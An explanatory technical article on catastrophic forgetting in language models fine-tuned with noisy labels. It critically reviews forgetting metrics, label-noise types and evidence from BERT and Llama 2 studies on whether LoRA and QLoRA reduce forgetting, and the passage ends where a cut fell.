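# Forgetting in Language Models Fine-Tuned on Noisy Labels, and Whether LoRA and QLoRA Reduce It

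## Forgetting, noisy labels, LoRA and QLoRA explained

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of previously learned abilities when a neural network learns something new. In language models it usually appears during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a pretrained model to a particular job. Suppose a company has a model that sorts customer emails by department and answers general questions well, and now wants it to flag complaints too. The company has 50,000 emails to train it on, labelled by a keyword rule that got some of them wrong. Before training, the company wants to know what the model will forget, whether the wrong labels will make the forgetting worse, and whether an adapter (a small set of added weights, trained in place of the model's own) would prevent it.

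The common advice is to fine-tune with an adapter such as LoRA or QLoRA. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small number of new ones beside them. QLoRA does the same with the original weights in compressed form. There is less reason than it seems to expect that freezing the original weights preserves old abilities, or that training so few new ones leaves little room to memorise wrong labels. Explaining why requires specifying what counts as forgetting, what kinds of wrong label there are, and what LoRA actually restricts.

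### Measuring the loss

The target task is the task of the new dataset, here complaints. Forgetting of an earlier fine-tuned task means the model gets worse at something it learned in an earlier round of fine-tuning, such as sorting emails by department. Forgetting of pretrained abilities means it gets worse at something it learned in pretraining that no fine-tuning dataset covered, such as arithmetic or general knowledge.

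For earlier fine-tuned tasks the usual measure goes back to Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. They trained a model on T tasks in turn and tested it on all of them after each one. Write R(i, j) for the accuracy on task j after training on task i. Then

forgetting = 1/(T − 1) × the sum of [R(i, i) − R(T, i)] for i = 1 to T − 1

In words: accuracy just after learning a task, minus accuracy on it at the end, averaged over all tasks except the last, which nothing has had a chance to overwrite. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato reported the same quantity with its sign reversed, under the name backward transfer. An invented example with three tasks:

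| Accuracy (%) | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on A | 90 | – | – |
| After training on B | 92 | 88 | – |
| After training on C | 78 | 86 | 91 |

Task A falls from 90 to 78, a loss of 12 points, and task B from 88 to 86, a loss of 2. Average forgetting is 7 points.

However, training on B raised accuracy on A to 92. In *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) argued for measuring forgetting from the best accuracy the model ever had on a task. By that definition, A lost 14 points and the average is 8. Both definitions are still in use, and *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) gives both. Two papers can therefore report different amounts of forgetting for identical results, so it helps to check which formula each one used.

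A more serious problem is that a model can show little forgetting because it learned little in the first place. Suppose another method first reaches only 70% on A and 68% on B, and ends at 69%, 67% and 66% on the three tasks. Its forgetting is 1 point, far below the earlier 7, but its final accuracy is lower on every task. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020) makes this point about any method that restrains learning of the current task. Chaudhry and colleagues call the failure to learn intransigence, and measure it as the gap between the model's accuracy on a new task and that of a reference model trained on all the data at once. The problem matters a good deal for LoRA, which restrains learning by design.

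Training length also affects forgetting. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a plain network on twenty tasks of rotated handwritten digits. Average accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 8 points with one pass through each task's data and by 40 points with five. Comparisons between methods are therefore hard to interpret when one method trained for longer.

Pretrained abilities need a different baseline, because pretraining has no point at which a given skill has just been learned. Researchers instead run the same benchmarks before and after fine-tuning. *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) did this with models of one to seven billion parameters, trained on five writing tasks in turn, from simplifying text to composing headlines. It expressed each drop as a percentage of the initial score and averaged over the five stages. The 7-billion-parameter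 Llama started at 37.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, and finished at 24.1%. It lost 13 points, or 35% of its initial score. But MMLU has four options per question, so blind guessing gets 25%, and measured against that, Llama lost its entire advantage over guessing. These models are old and had modest initial scores, so the size of the drop can't be assumed to hold for current ones.

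### What an average hides

If fine-tuning makes a model forget the answers to ten questions and get ten others right for the first time, its accuracy stays the same. That may be acceptable for sorting emails, since one email is much like another, but facts are not interchangeable. As Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They compared models question by question on twelve benchmarks, counting changes from right to wrong as forgetting and changes from wrong to right as gains.

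In one comparison, they tested the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, an open-weight model, against the version tuned to follow instructions. The tuned model had forgotten 8.2% of the questions and gained 11.0%, which an ordinary before-and-after comparison would have shown as a mild improvement. Results also varied by subject. In mathematics the model forgot 4.2% and gained 19.0%, while on a "culture" group, made up of one task on sports and one on film recommendations, it forgot 16.5% and gained 5.2%.

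These figures already contain a correction for guessing. Some correction is clearly necessary, because a model that answers yes-or-no questions at random, before and after training, will "forget" 25% of them without ever having known anything. For a test with k options, Harmon and colleagues subtract

(1 − accuracy before)/(k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

The formula probably subtracts too little. For example, suppose a model scores 60% on a four-option test both times and its knowledge has not changed. If it either knows an answer or guesses evenly, as Harmon and colleagues assume, it knows 46.7% of the answers and guesses the other 53.3%. The formula subtracts 5.3 points. But the model guesses on the same questions both times, so a correct guess becomes a wrong one on 53.3% × ¼ × ¾ = 10% of the test. That leaves almost 5 points of apparent forgetting, although the model has forgotten nothing.

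Some of the 8.2% is therefore probably due to luck. The contrast between mathematics and culture is more reliable, because guessing produces about as many gains as losses and cannot explain a large gap between the two.

### Lost format and lost knowledge

A model may answer a benchmark question wrongly even though it hasn't lost the relevant knowledge. Harmon and colleagues found that Qwen models further trained on code sometimes responded to a plain factual question with a reply followed by a program. The answer was often inside the code, where automatic scoring had trouble finding it. Much of the apparent forgetting disappeared when they put a few worked examples in the prompt. Another code-trained model kept writing out a number when the test required the letter of an option.

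In 2024 Zhang, Cao and colleagues, in *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?*, tried to separate the two kinds of loss. They fine-tuned Llama 2 for ten epochs (passes through the data) on Alpaca, a collection of instructions with answers. They then took copies of the model from different points in the fine-tuning and briefly trained each one on about 40,000 passages of ordinary web text, similar to what Llama 2 had read in pretraining. This "restoring" step was meant to bring back the model's familiarity with plain text without teaching it anything new, so they chose passages that a Llama model already predicted well. Afterwards, the restored copies predicted separate web text about as well as the original model did.

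Copies from early in fine-tuning mostly scored below the original on knowledge benchmarks, but after restoring they scored close to the original or above it. Zhang and colleagues call this pseudo forgetting, meaning that the model still had the facts but had drifted away from a style of text. Later copies also improved with restoring but stayed below the original, which the researchers call actual forgetting. The shift from pseudo to actual forgetting came after about four epochs for the 7-billion-parameter model and about two for the 13-billion-parameter model.

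The timing of that turning point is approximate, because the smaller model's MMLU scores varied by only about six points. The web text may also have restored a few facts despite the precautions, in which case real loss of knowledge began earlier than the results suggest. The distinction is still useful when deciding how to repair a damaged model, because a lost format may need only a better prompt or a little retraining, whereas lost knowledge has to be taught again.

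Recent theory makes the distinction between the two less clear. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple classifier that can express each answer in several wordings. For example, "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" all answer 2 + 2. The tasks share one rule for which answer is correct. The source of the training answers, called the teacher, always follows that rule but uses some wordings more often than others. The classifier scores each wording by adding a part for its meaning and a part for its style, then chooses the wording with the highest total.

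If the teacher nearly always words "yes" the same way but words "no" in several ways, training raises the score of that one "yes" wording on inputs like those in the new task. On close cases, it can then score higher than the best "no" wording, even where "no" is right. Liang and colleagues proved that, under stated conditions and over a limited stretch of training, a classifier with no errors on its first task will start making errors on it after ordinary fine-tuning on a second task. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the correct meaning kept the error at zero.

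The proof covers a linear model with two classes and fixed input features, so it establishes a mechanism but not how large the effect is in a real language model. Training on correctly labeled data can itself cause forgetting, so in experiments with noisy labels, only the forgetting beyond that in a clean-label run can be attributed to the wrong labels.

### Kinds of wrong label

Label noise means wrong labels in training data, and the noise rate is the fraction of labels that are wrong. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) lists annotator mistakes, imperfect preprocessing and automatic collection such as web scraping among the sources of noise. The noise rate alone is a poor guide to the harm, which also depends on which examples are mislabeled and which wrong labels they have.

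Under symmetric noise, a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. For example, if news articles are labelled with four topics (world, sport, business and technology) and the noise rate is 30%, a sport article has a 70% chance of keeping its correct label and a 10% chance of getting each of the other three. With K classes and a noise rate of ε, each wrong class has probability ε/(K − 1). Researchers often use symmetric noise because they can produce it with a few lines of code.

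Under asymmetric noise, the probability of each wrong label depends on the true class. For example, business articles might often be labeled technology but almost never sport, because people confuse some topics more than others. Every business article still has the same chance of being mislabeled.

Under instance-dependent noise, the chance that an article is mislabelled depends on its content. For example, a report on a football club's share price is more likely to be mislabelled as "sport" than an ordinary earnings report is.

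With symmetric noise at 30%, about 70% of the articles in any large group of similar ones still have the correct label. A model that learns the general pattern will be right, and it can reproduce the wrong labels only by memorising individual articles. With instance-dependent noise, most or all articles about football finance may have the wrong label. The error is then a general pattern too, and the model can learn it as easily as a correct one. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites a 2022 example from Zhu and colleagues, who found that BERT, an early pretrained language model, was robust to synthetic noise but degraded substantially under realistic, instance-dependent noise.

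Weak labels are labels that a rule or a smaller model produces automatically, and their errors are mostly instance-dependent. The company's keyword rule, for example, might mark every email containing "refund" as a complaint. It would then mislabel "Thank you for the quick refund" and every other grateful email containing the word, and it would miss angry messages that never use it. A smaller model also tends to make similar mistakes on similar inputs, though the pattern is harder to see. These errors do not average out when the same rule or model labels more data, because it keeps making them.

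This limits what experiments with random flips can establish. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* flipped positive and negative review labels at rates of 20%, 30% and 40%. Doing well on such a test shows that a method resists memorising scattered mistakes. It does not establish whether the method would resist learning a consistent false pattern, which is the more pressing question for cheaply labelled data.

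### How LoRA and QLoRA work

A language model consists largely of weight matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Full fine-tuning may change every entry of every matrix. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to freeze a pretrained matrix W₀ and to learn a correction to it as the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k. The number r is called the rank, and α is a constant that scales the correction. A starts with random values and B with all zeros, so their product is zero and the model is initially identical to the pretrained one. Training changes only A and B. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that adapting to a task takes only a low-rank change, and in their tests on GPT-3 a rank of one or two was enough to learn the target task.

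LoRA trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. According to *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), the number of trainable parameters for one matrix is the rank times the sum of inputs and outputs, compared with inputs times outputs for the full matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16, LoRA trains 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 parameters instead of 16,777,216, or a little under 0.8%.

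The matrix takes a list of 4,096 numbers as input. A reduces the list to 16 numbers, and B turns those 16 into a correction to the output. The correction therefore depends on only 16 features of the input and can change the output in at most 16 independent directions. If an input has none of those features, the adapter doesn't change the matrix's output. This restriction is the best reason to expect LoRA to forget less than full fine-tuning.

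This is only an expectation, because nothing in the formula limits the size of the correction or keeps the 16 features separate from those that earlier abilities rely on. With the adapter attached, the model computes with W, so leaving W₀ unchanged does not guarantee that the model will behave as before. The restriction also loosens as the rank rises. Hu and colleagues describe LoRA, applied to all the weight matrices, as roughly approaching full fine-tuning when the rank grows large.

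Freezing the original weights does guarantee that removing the adapter restores the old model, though the new skill is lost. That could be enough for the company with the emails if it always knows in advance which job a message needs and can switch the adapter on or off. It doesn't help if one model has to do both jobs at once. Keeping a copy of the old weights would also make full fine-tuning reversible, but it would take much more storage. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues put the full model at 350 gigabytes and a small adapter at 35 megabytes.

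In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) trained LoRA adapters on a frozen base model stored in 4 bits per weight, which let them fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on a single 48-gigabyte graphics card. They reported no loss of performance on the target task compared with 16-bit fine-tuning, but this result does not show whether the model keeps its earlier abilities.

### Three questions that need separate answers

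The claim that adapters protect a model from noisy labels can mean several things, and people often treat evidence for one meaning as evidence for another.

To test whether LoRA limits forgetting, an experimenter trains the same model with LoRA and with full fine-tuning on the same data, then compares how well each version retains the model's earlier abilities. This test does not require noisy labels. The experimenter also has to report accuracy on the target task, since otherwise a method that preserved those abilities only because it learned very little would appear to limit forgetting.

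To test whether LoRA limits the fitting of wrong labels, an experimenter corrupts the training labels and measures accuracy on a correctly labelled test set for the target task. This test does not require measuring the model's earlier abilities, and *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* does not measure them.

LoRA could reduce forgetting overall and score better on a noisy target task without reducing the extra forgetting that wrong labels cause. Suppose full fine-tuning lowers accuracy on earlier tasks by 6 points with clean labels and 14 with noisy ones, while LoRA lowers it by 2 and 10. LoRA causes less forgetting in both cases, but noise adds 8 points of loss with either method. If LoRA instead lowered accuracy by 2 and 4 points, noise would add only 2, so LoRA would have prevented most of the extra forgetting. Distinguishing these cases requires four runs, one for each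 combination of method and label quality, with a test of earlier abilities after each run. Including QLoRA raises the number to six, and no known study has done all six.

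## BERT trained on one classification task after another

*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (Pandey, 2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning by training BERT-base, an encoder with about 110 million parameters, on four tasks in turn. An encoder turns a text into a list of numbers, and a small output layer uses them to pick a class. Pandey added no noise to the tasks' labels, so the results concern forgetting in general, not the effect of wrong labels.

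The four tasks come from GLUE, a standard collection of English language tests, and each has two possible answers. BERT first learned RTE (does one sentence follow from another?), then MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?), CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) and finally SST-2 (is a film-review excerpt positive or negative?). Pandey capped SST-2 at 2,000 training examples.

The LoRA runs used rank 8 and adapted only the query and value matrices, two of the matrices each layer uses to relate words to one another. Pandey trained with both methods for three epochs per task at the same learning rate (the size of each training step) and repeated the comparison with five random seeds. Pandey applied Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's measure of forgetting to the first three tasks.

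Full fine-tuning lost an average of 19.9 percentage points to forgetting, and LoRA lost 0.6. The gap is unlikely to be chance, because the full fine-tuning run that forgot least still lost 12.1 points, while the LoRA run that forgot most lost 2.1. Full fine-tuning lost 23.7 points on MRPC, 21.4 on CoLA and 14.4 on RTE. LoRA lost 3.3 points on RTE and almost none on MRPC, and it improved slightly on CoLA.

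But the fully fine-tuned model still ended up more accurate. Its final average over the four tasks was 64.5%, against 59.5% for LoRA.

### Low forgetting and low accuracy

Both results can hold because the two models had very different accuracies just after learning each task, averaging 79.4% for full fine-tuning and 60.0% for LoRA. Pandey does not list these accuracies task by task, but their average can be calculated from the other figures. Only three of the four tasks can be forgotten, so the average equals the final average accuracy plus three quarters of the average forgetting.

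The same calculation works for Pandey's smaller sets of runs, each with at least three seeds. One used RoBERTa-base, a close relative of BERT. Another used elastic weight consolidation, which leaves all weights trainable but penalises changes to those that mattered for earlier tasks.

| Average over four tasks (%) | Just after learning | Forgetting (points) | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, full fine-tuning | 79.4 | 19.9 | 64.5 |
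| BERT, LoRA | 60.0 | 0.6 | 59.5 |
| RoBERTa, full fine-tuning | 83.0 | 24.2 | 64.8 |
| RoBERTa, LoRA | 60.6 | 1.7 | 59.3 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 78.6 | 15.5 | 67.0 |
| Always giving the commonest answer | 60.3 | 0 | 60.3 |

The last row is my reason for doubting that LoRA protected much here.

 

*Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) lists the share of each class in the validation sets. In MRPC, for example, 68.4% of the pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answers "paraphrase" scores 68.4%. Always giving the most common answer scores an average of 60.3% across the four tasks, slightly more than BERT with LoRA scored just after training on each one. This average doesn't prove that LoRA learned nothing, since it may have learned one task and done badly on another, but a model that learned very little would have little to forget.

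The training settings make this likely. Pandey used a learning rate of 0.00002 for both methods, a common choice for full fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues searched for good LoRA settings for RoBERTa-base on these tasks and chose rates 20 to 25 times as high, training for 30 to 80 epochs instead of Pandey's three. LoRA's correction starts at zero, so a few small steps leave the model close to where it began.

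Full fine-tuning also ended with low accuracy, only about four points above always giving the same answer. Some or all of that margin may come from SST-2, which no later task could overwrite. Elastic weight consolidation forgot far more than LoRA but had the highest final accuracy, so ranking the methods by forgetting alone would get their order by final accuracy mostly wrong.

When both methods learn their tasks, either one can forget less. Ahmad, Zheng and Cao (2026), in *On Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Decomposition-Based Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, trained image classifiers on four tasks, from bird species to sports, and chose a learning rate for each method separately. LoRA's rate was ten times that of full fine-tuning. Calculated the same way as before, accuracy reached about 98% for both methods before forgetting. LoRA then forgot twice as much as full fine-tuning in the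 smaller model (14.9 points against 7.4), but a third as much in the larger one (2.3 against 6.9). Raising the rank reduced forgetting in the smaller model, the opposite of what one would expect if a tighter restriction always protected more. These are image models, and Ahmad and colleagues don't report how much the results varied across reruns, but their comparison avoids the main weakness of the BERT study.

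### Where the retention comes from

Pandey attributes LoRA's low forgetting to freezing the pretrained layers (the "backbone") rather than to low rank itself. To test this, Pandey froze different amounts of BERT and trained the rest normally. Average forgetting was 14.8 points with the top two of the twelve layers trainable and 13.2 with only the top layer trainable. It fell to 5.2 when Pandey also froze the attention part of the top layer, and to 3.1 when Pandey froze all twelve layers and trained only the small classifier above them. In these runs, average forgetting with LoRA on every layer was 2.6 points.

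A frozen BERT with an ordinary classifier on top forgot roughly as little as LoRA did, without any low-rank matrices, which supports Pandey's explanation. However, Pandey's table of these runs lists no accuracies, and a model with fewer trainable parts may also have learned less.

Pandey also averaged each model's internal representations of the texts in each task, then measured how closely the averages for different tasks pointed in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same. In GPT-2, a small generative model, the similarity was 0.999 with the backbone frozen and 0.894 after full fine-tuning. In another experiment, it fell gradually from 0.998 to 0.991 as Pandey unfroze more layers, and then to 0.854 under full fine-tuning. Pandey takes this as a sign that freezing preserves features the tasks share.

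This evidence is weaker than that from the freezing runs. A frozen backbone cannot change its representations, so a value near 1 mostly describes GPT-2 before any fine-tuning. Zheng, Qiu and Ma (2023), in *Learn or Recall?*, found that the representations in such models lie in a narrow cone, which makes almost any two tasks look alike. A lower value may just mean that the model has learned to tell the tasks apart. Full fine-tuning also had the higher mean accuracy in the first GPT-2 experiment, at 70.1% against 67.1%.

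A more direct test is to freeze a model after it has trained on all the tasks, then train a new output layer for each old task. Tao, Feng and Zhao (2023) did this in *Can BERT Refrain from Forgetting on Sequential Tasks?* after fully fine-tuning BERT-base on five text classification tasks. With new output layers, its average accuracy was between 75.2% and 76.8%, depending on the task order, close to the 78.9% of a BERT trained on all five tasks together. Zheng and colleagues found a similar contrast in generative models trained on fifteen groups of user requests. Accuracy with the original output layer fell from about 98% to 10%, while accuracy with a new one barely declined after the second group.

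The new output layers were trained on the old tasks' full training data, so these scores are an upper limit on what the models retained. Even so, full fine-tuning evidently preserved most of the useful information. Much of the forgetting happened because the old output layer no longer matched the representations it received.

### Did the tasks share an output layer?

That makes it important whether each of Pandey's tasks had an output layer of its own. Pandey does not say, but the parameter count suggests that they shared one. Rank-8 LoRA on two 768 × 768 matrices in each of twelve layers has

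12 × 2 × 8 × (768 + 768) = 294,912 parameters

Pandey reports 296,450 trainable parameters. Of these, 1,538 make up one two-way output layer (768 × 2 weights and 2 constants), whereas four such layers would need 6,152. The count alone doesn't show whether the tasks shared one output layer, because a program that swapped in a different layer for each task would report the same number.

Pandey added two more tasks, QNLI and WNLI, to the LoRA sequence and ran it with three seeds. Forgetting averaged 5.6 points, but MRPC alone lost between 35.8 and 37.5. Always answering "paraphrase" on MRPC scores 68.4% and always answering "not a paraphrase" scores 31.6%, a difference of 36.8 points. Most likely, the model gave nearly every MRPC pair the same answer, then switched to the opposite answer after training on later tasks. QNLI training could have caused this switch by altering an output layer that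 MRPC also used. The switch would be harder to explain if MRPC had kept its own layer, since the adapter seems to have changed the rest of the model so little.

With a shared output layer, the same two outputs have to mean "paraphrase" and "not a paraphrase" for one task and "positive" and "negative" for another. This conflict may account for some of the 19.9 points lost under full fine-tuning. Separate layers would have avoided it, and the gap between the methods would then probably have been smaller. The company sorting its emails would normally use one output layer for departments and another for complaints, so Pandey's figures may overstate how much it would lose from full fine-tuning.

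To reduce forgetting, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model on the first task only, then froze it along with each old output layer. This matched or beat more elaborate methods in their tests. The result supports the case for freezing, but the model had already adapted to one task before they froze it.

### Larger models that answer in words

A generative model usually produces its answer with the same word-predicting layer it used in pretraining, so it has no separate classifier to overwrite. Early experiments by Luo and colleagues in 2023, on five writing tasks, showed that such a model can still forget.

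Luo and colleagues found that larger models forgot more. Across four sizes of BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, the average relative loss on MMLU rose from 9.5% at 1.1 billion parameters to 18.4% at 7.1 billion. But the smallest model's score fell from 27.2% to 23.8% and the largest model's from 33.1% to 25.6%, so both ended near the 25% expected from guessing. As Luo and colleagues suggest, the larger model could drop further because it started with a higher score, so this result is poor evidence that size itself makes a model forget more.

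Luo and colleagues found mixed results for prior instruction tuning. Alpaca, a version of Llama already tuned on 52,000 varied instructions, scored 29.9% on MMLU at the end of training, compared with 24.1% for Llama. But BLOOMZ, the instruction-tuned version of BLOOM, lost more than BLOOM did. Mixing 10,000 general instructions into the new training data helped more clearly. Llama's score on the humanities part of MMLU fell from 34.7% to 30.0% with them and to 26.8% without them. The study did not compare LoRA with full fine-tuning.

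Haque (2025), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, trained twelve generative models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on SST-2, MRPC, CoLA and MNLI in turn, which is closer to the BERT experiment. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each prompt described the task, and the model answered in words such as "positive" or "paraphrase", so the tasks did not have to share two unnamed outputs.

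Reported forgetting ranged from 0.02 for Phi-3.5-mini to 0.935 for Qwen2.5-14B. These scores look like sums over the tasks, because one of the learning scores is 1.12 and an average gain in accuracy can't exceed 1. Phi-3.5-mini also started at 69% and had less to learn than Qwen2.5-7B, which started at 56%. Qwen2.5-7B forgot about 25 times as much, yet the two finished at 77% and 76%.

The figures for Qwen2.5-14B are inconsistent. By Haque's definitions, learning minus forgetting equals the change from initial to final accuracy. Qwen2.5-14B has a learning score of 0.66 and a forgetting score of 0.935, so its accuracy should have fallen, but Haque reports a rise from 71% to 80%. Haque also reports no reruns and does not say whether the models were trained with adapters or fully fine-tuned. The study is reasonable evidence that models differ in how much they forget, but it cannot show whether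 LoRA helps.

A small encoder is useful because researchers can train it many times, freezing one part after another to find which part causes the loss. The BERT experiments make it plausible that changing the pretrained layers less reduces the damage. They don't show how much arithmetic or general knowledge a large generative model would lose, because BERT never had those abilities to a comparable degree. The size of the effect may also differ, since Ahmad and colleagues found opposite results in two sizes of the same image model. Measuring the loss in generative models requires experiments on those models, such as the ones that measured the tradeoff between learning and forgetting in Llama 2 trained on code and mathematics.

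## Llama 2 trained on code and mathematics

The belief that LoRA protects a model's earlier abilities comes largely from an experiment with Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2023. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained the model on code and on mathematics, with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, and measured what each version learned and lost. People usually cite the paper for its finding that LoRA forgets less, but its finding that LoRA learns less matters as much.

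The results in this section concern forgetting in ordinary fine-tuning. Neither Biderman and colleagues nor the other researchers deliberately mislabelled training data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote some of the examples, so some of those are probably wrong, but nobody measured or varied how many.

### Two kinds of training

In continued pretraining, a model keeps learning to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in ordinary text, but the text now comes from a single field. Biderman and colleagues used up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or of web pages about mathematics. In instruction tuning, a model learns from questions paired with answers. Their code dataset for this held 73 million tokens and their mathematics dataset 103 million, and they trained the models for up to 16 passes through the data. Instruction tuning is closer to training on the company's complaint emails, because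 every example has an answer that could be wrong.

The LoRA models had rank 16, 64 or 256, with adapters on all the weight matrices in every layer. The researchers searched for a good learning rate separately for LoRA and for full fine-tuning, whereas Pandey had used one rate for both. In instruction tuning, LoRA's best rates were about ten times as high.

For the target tasks, the tests were HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems in arithmetic. For forgetting, Biderman and colleagues averaged the accuracy on three multiple-choice tests:

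- HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday event.
- WinoGrande asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to.
- ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions.

I call this average the retained score. The scoring program compares the probabilities the model gives to the options, so the format of the model's reply can't lower its score.

Random guessing would score about 33% on this average, because WinoGrande has two options per question and the other tests usually have four. The most lightly trained LoRA models scored about 65%, so the original Llama 2 probably scored about the same. A fall from 65% to 50% would remove almost half of the model's advantage over guessing.

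### Scores after equal training

In three of the four experiments, the target and retained scores can be compared at the end of the longest runs. The LoRA models in this comparison have rank 256.

| Training | Full: target (%) | LoRA: target (%) | Full: retained (%) | LoRA: retained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code pretraining, 20 billion tokens | 26.3 | 22.4 | 54.5 | 61.7 |
| Mathematics pretraining, 20 billion tokens | 29.3 | 20.2 | 61.8 | 61.6 |
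| Mathematics instruction tuning, 16 epochs | 59.9 | 59.4 | 55.9 | 56.7 |

"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" describes only the first row, where LoRA scored 7 points higher than full fine-tuning on the old abilities but gained less programming skill. In mathematics pretraining, LoRA learned 9 points less than full fine-tuning and retained no more. In mathematics instruction tuning, the two methods scored almost the same on both measures. Biderman and colleagues trained one model for each combination of method, dataset and length, so differences of a point or less may be chance.

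The fourth experiment, instruction tuning on code, caused the most forgetting. After 16 epochs, the retained score was 41.4% with full fine-tuning, only 8 points above guessing. With LoRA, it was 50.9% at rank 64 and 51.7% at rank 256. LoRA reduced forgetting, but the LoRA models still lost almost half of their original lead over guessing.

The kind of new data seems to affect forgetting more than the fine-tuning method does. Biderman and colleagues note that the mathematics web pages, which caused the least forgetting, consist largely of English sentences. These pages resemble Llama 2's pretraining data far more than Python does. A company's emails are also ordinary prose, so by this reasoning training on them should cause less forgetting than training on code, though the study included no classification task.

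Rank had a smaller effect on forgetting than the length of training. The code instruction models after four epochs show what a lower rank costs:

| Rank | HumanEval (%) | Retained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 35.8 | 65.2 |
| 64 | 41.7 | 63.2 |
| 256 | 49.8 | 63.1 |

Lowering the rank from 256 to 16 raised the retained score by 2 points but lowered the programming score by 14 points. Training the rank-256 model for 16 epochs instead of 4 lowered its retained score by 11 points.

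### The learning-forgetting curve

Biderman and colleagues also asked whether LoRA forgets less for the same amount of learning. They plotted each trained model as a point, with its target score on one axis and its retained score on the other. Longer training moves a model along a curve, usually towards more learning and more forgetting. One method is better than another if its curve has a higher retained score at the same target score.

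Three of the models trained on Python code make a small worked example:

| Model | Tokens | HumanEval (%) | Retained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 20 billion | 26.3 | 54.5 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 20 billion | 22.4 | 61.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 4 billion | 21.8 | 59.9 |

After 20 billion training tokens each, LoRA retains 7.2 points more than full fine-tuning. But full fine-tuning reached about the same programming score as LoRA after only 4 billion tokens, and LoRA retains only 1.8 points more than that model. Most of the 7.2-point difference therefore arose because the fully fine-tuned model had learned more by 20 billion tokens.

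The same comparison gives the opposite result for code instruction tuning. LoRA at rank 256 reached 49.8% on HumanEval after four epochs, and full fine-tuning reached 49.7% after eight. Their retained scores were 63.1% and 44.6%, a gap of 18.5 points. The tie on HumanEval is slightly uncertain, because full fine-tuning did better after four epochs when the researchers sampled programs with more randomness. But LoRA's retained score was still 12 points higher when both methods were compared after four epochs. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that LoRA can protect a model from forgetting without simply learning less.

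Full fine-tuning did better in mathematics. After two epochs of instruction tuning, it scored 64.1% on GSM8K and retained 59.9%. LoRA at rank 256 also retained 59.9%, after four epochs, but scored 62.5% on GSM8K, and no LoRA model reached 64.1% at any training length. Biderman and colleagues conclude that LoRA can offer the better tradeoff for code, and full fine-tuning for mathematics. This conclusion may depend on the learning rate. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) found in *Optimizer-Model Consistency* that full fine-tuning could beat LoRA on both measures once they also tried lower rates.

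### What the restriction does

LoRA is based on the hypothesis that fine-tuning needs only a low-rank change to the weights. Biderman and colleagues tested this by subtracting the original weights from those of the fully fine-tuned Python model and counting the independent directions needed to capture 90% of the difference. Even after 0.25 billion tokens, the count was 10 to 100 times the usual LoRA rank, and it grew with further training.

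This may explain why LoRA learned less from 20 billion tokens. It does not prove that learning Python requires such a high rank, because full fine-tuning does not favor low-rank solutions, even if a good one exists. Biderman and colleagues acknowledge this. They did not repeat the analysis for instruction tuning, where LoRA with rank 256 matched full fine-tuning.

They also compared LoRA with two standard methods for reducing overfitting: weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, and attention dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model's attention during training. On the code instructions, models trained with either method learned and forgot about as much as models trained with plain full fine-tuning. LoRA at rank 256 learned as much as they did and forgot less, so it reduces forgetting more than these general methods do, at least at the strengths tested.

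Biderman and colleagues repeated the comparison on a broader dataset, Tülu-v2-mix, which contains about 326,000 conversations, mathematics problems, programs and other examples. After two epochs, full fine-tuning had the highest retained score, 66.0%, compared with 64.9% to 65.3% for LoRA. After six epochs, its score had fallen to 62.1%, while LoRA scored between 62.9% at rank 256 and 65.7% at rank 16.

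The extra epochs hardly changed the fully fine-tuned model's scores for conversation and general knowledge, and its GSM8K score fell from 32.4% to 30.3%. Here, stopping after two epochs would have prevented the forgetting without reducing performance or requiring an adapter.

### A scaling law for forgetting

Stopping training early sometimes has a drawback. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Kalajdzievski (2024) measured how forgetting grows during a single pass through the data, before a model starts to overfit. Kalajdzievski used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 2 7B chat, which Meta had already trained to hold conversations and refuse harmful requests. The experiments covered six ranks from 8 to 256, and each run lasted 260 steps of 32 examples. The two datasets were OpenOrca, a set of instructions with answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the text of 100 news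 articles from September 2023, which were too recent to be in Llama 2's training data.

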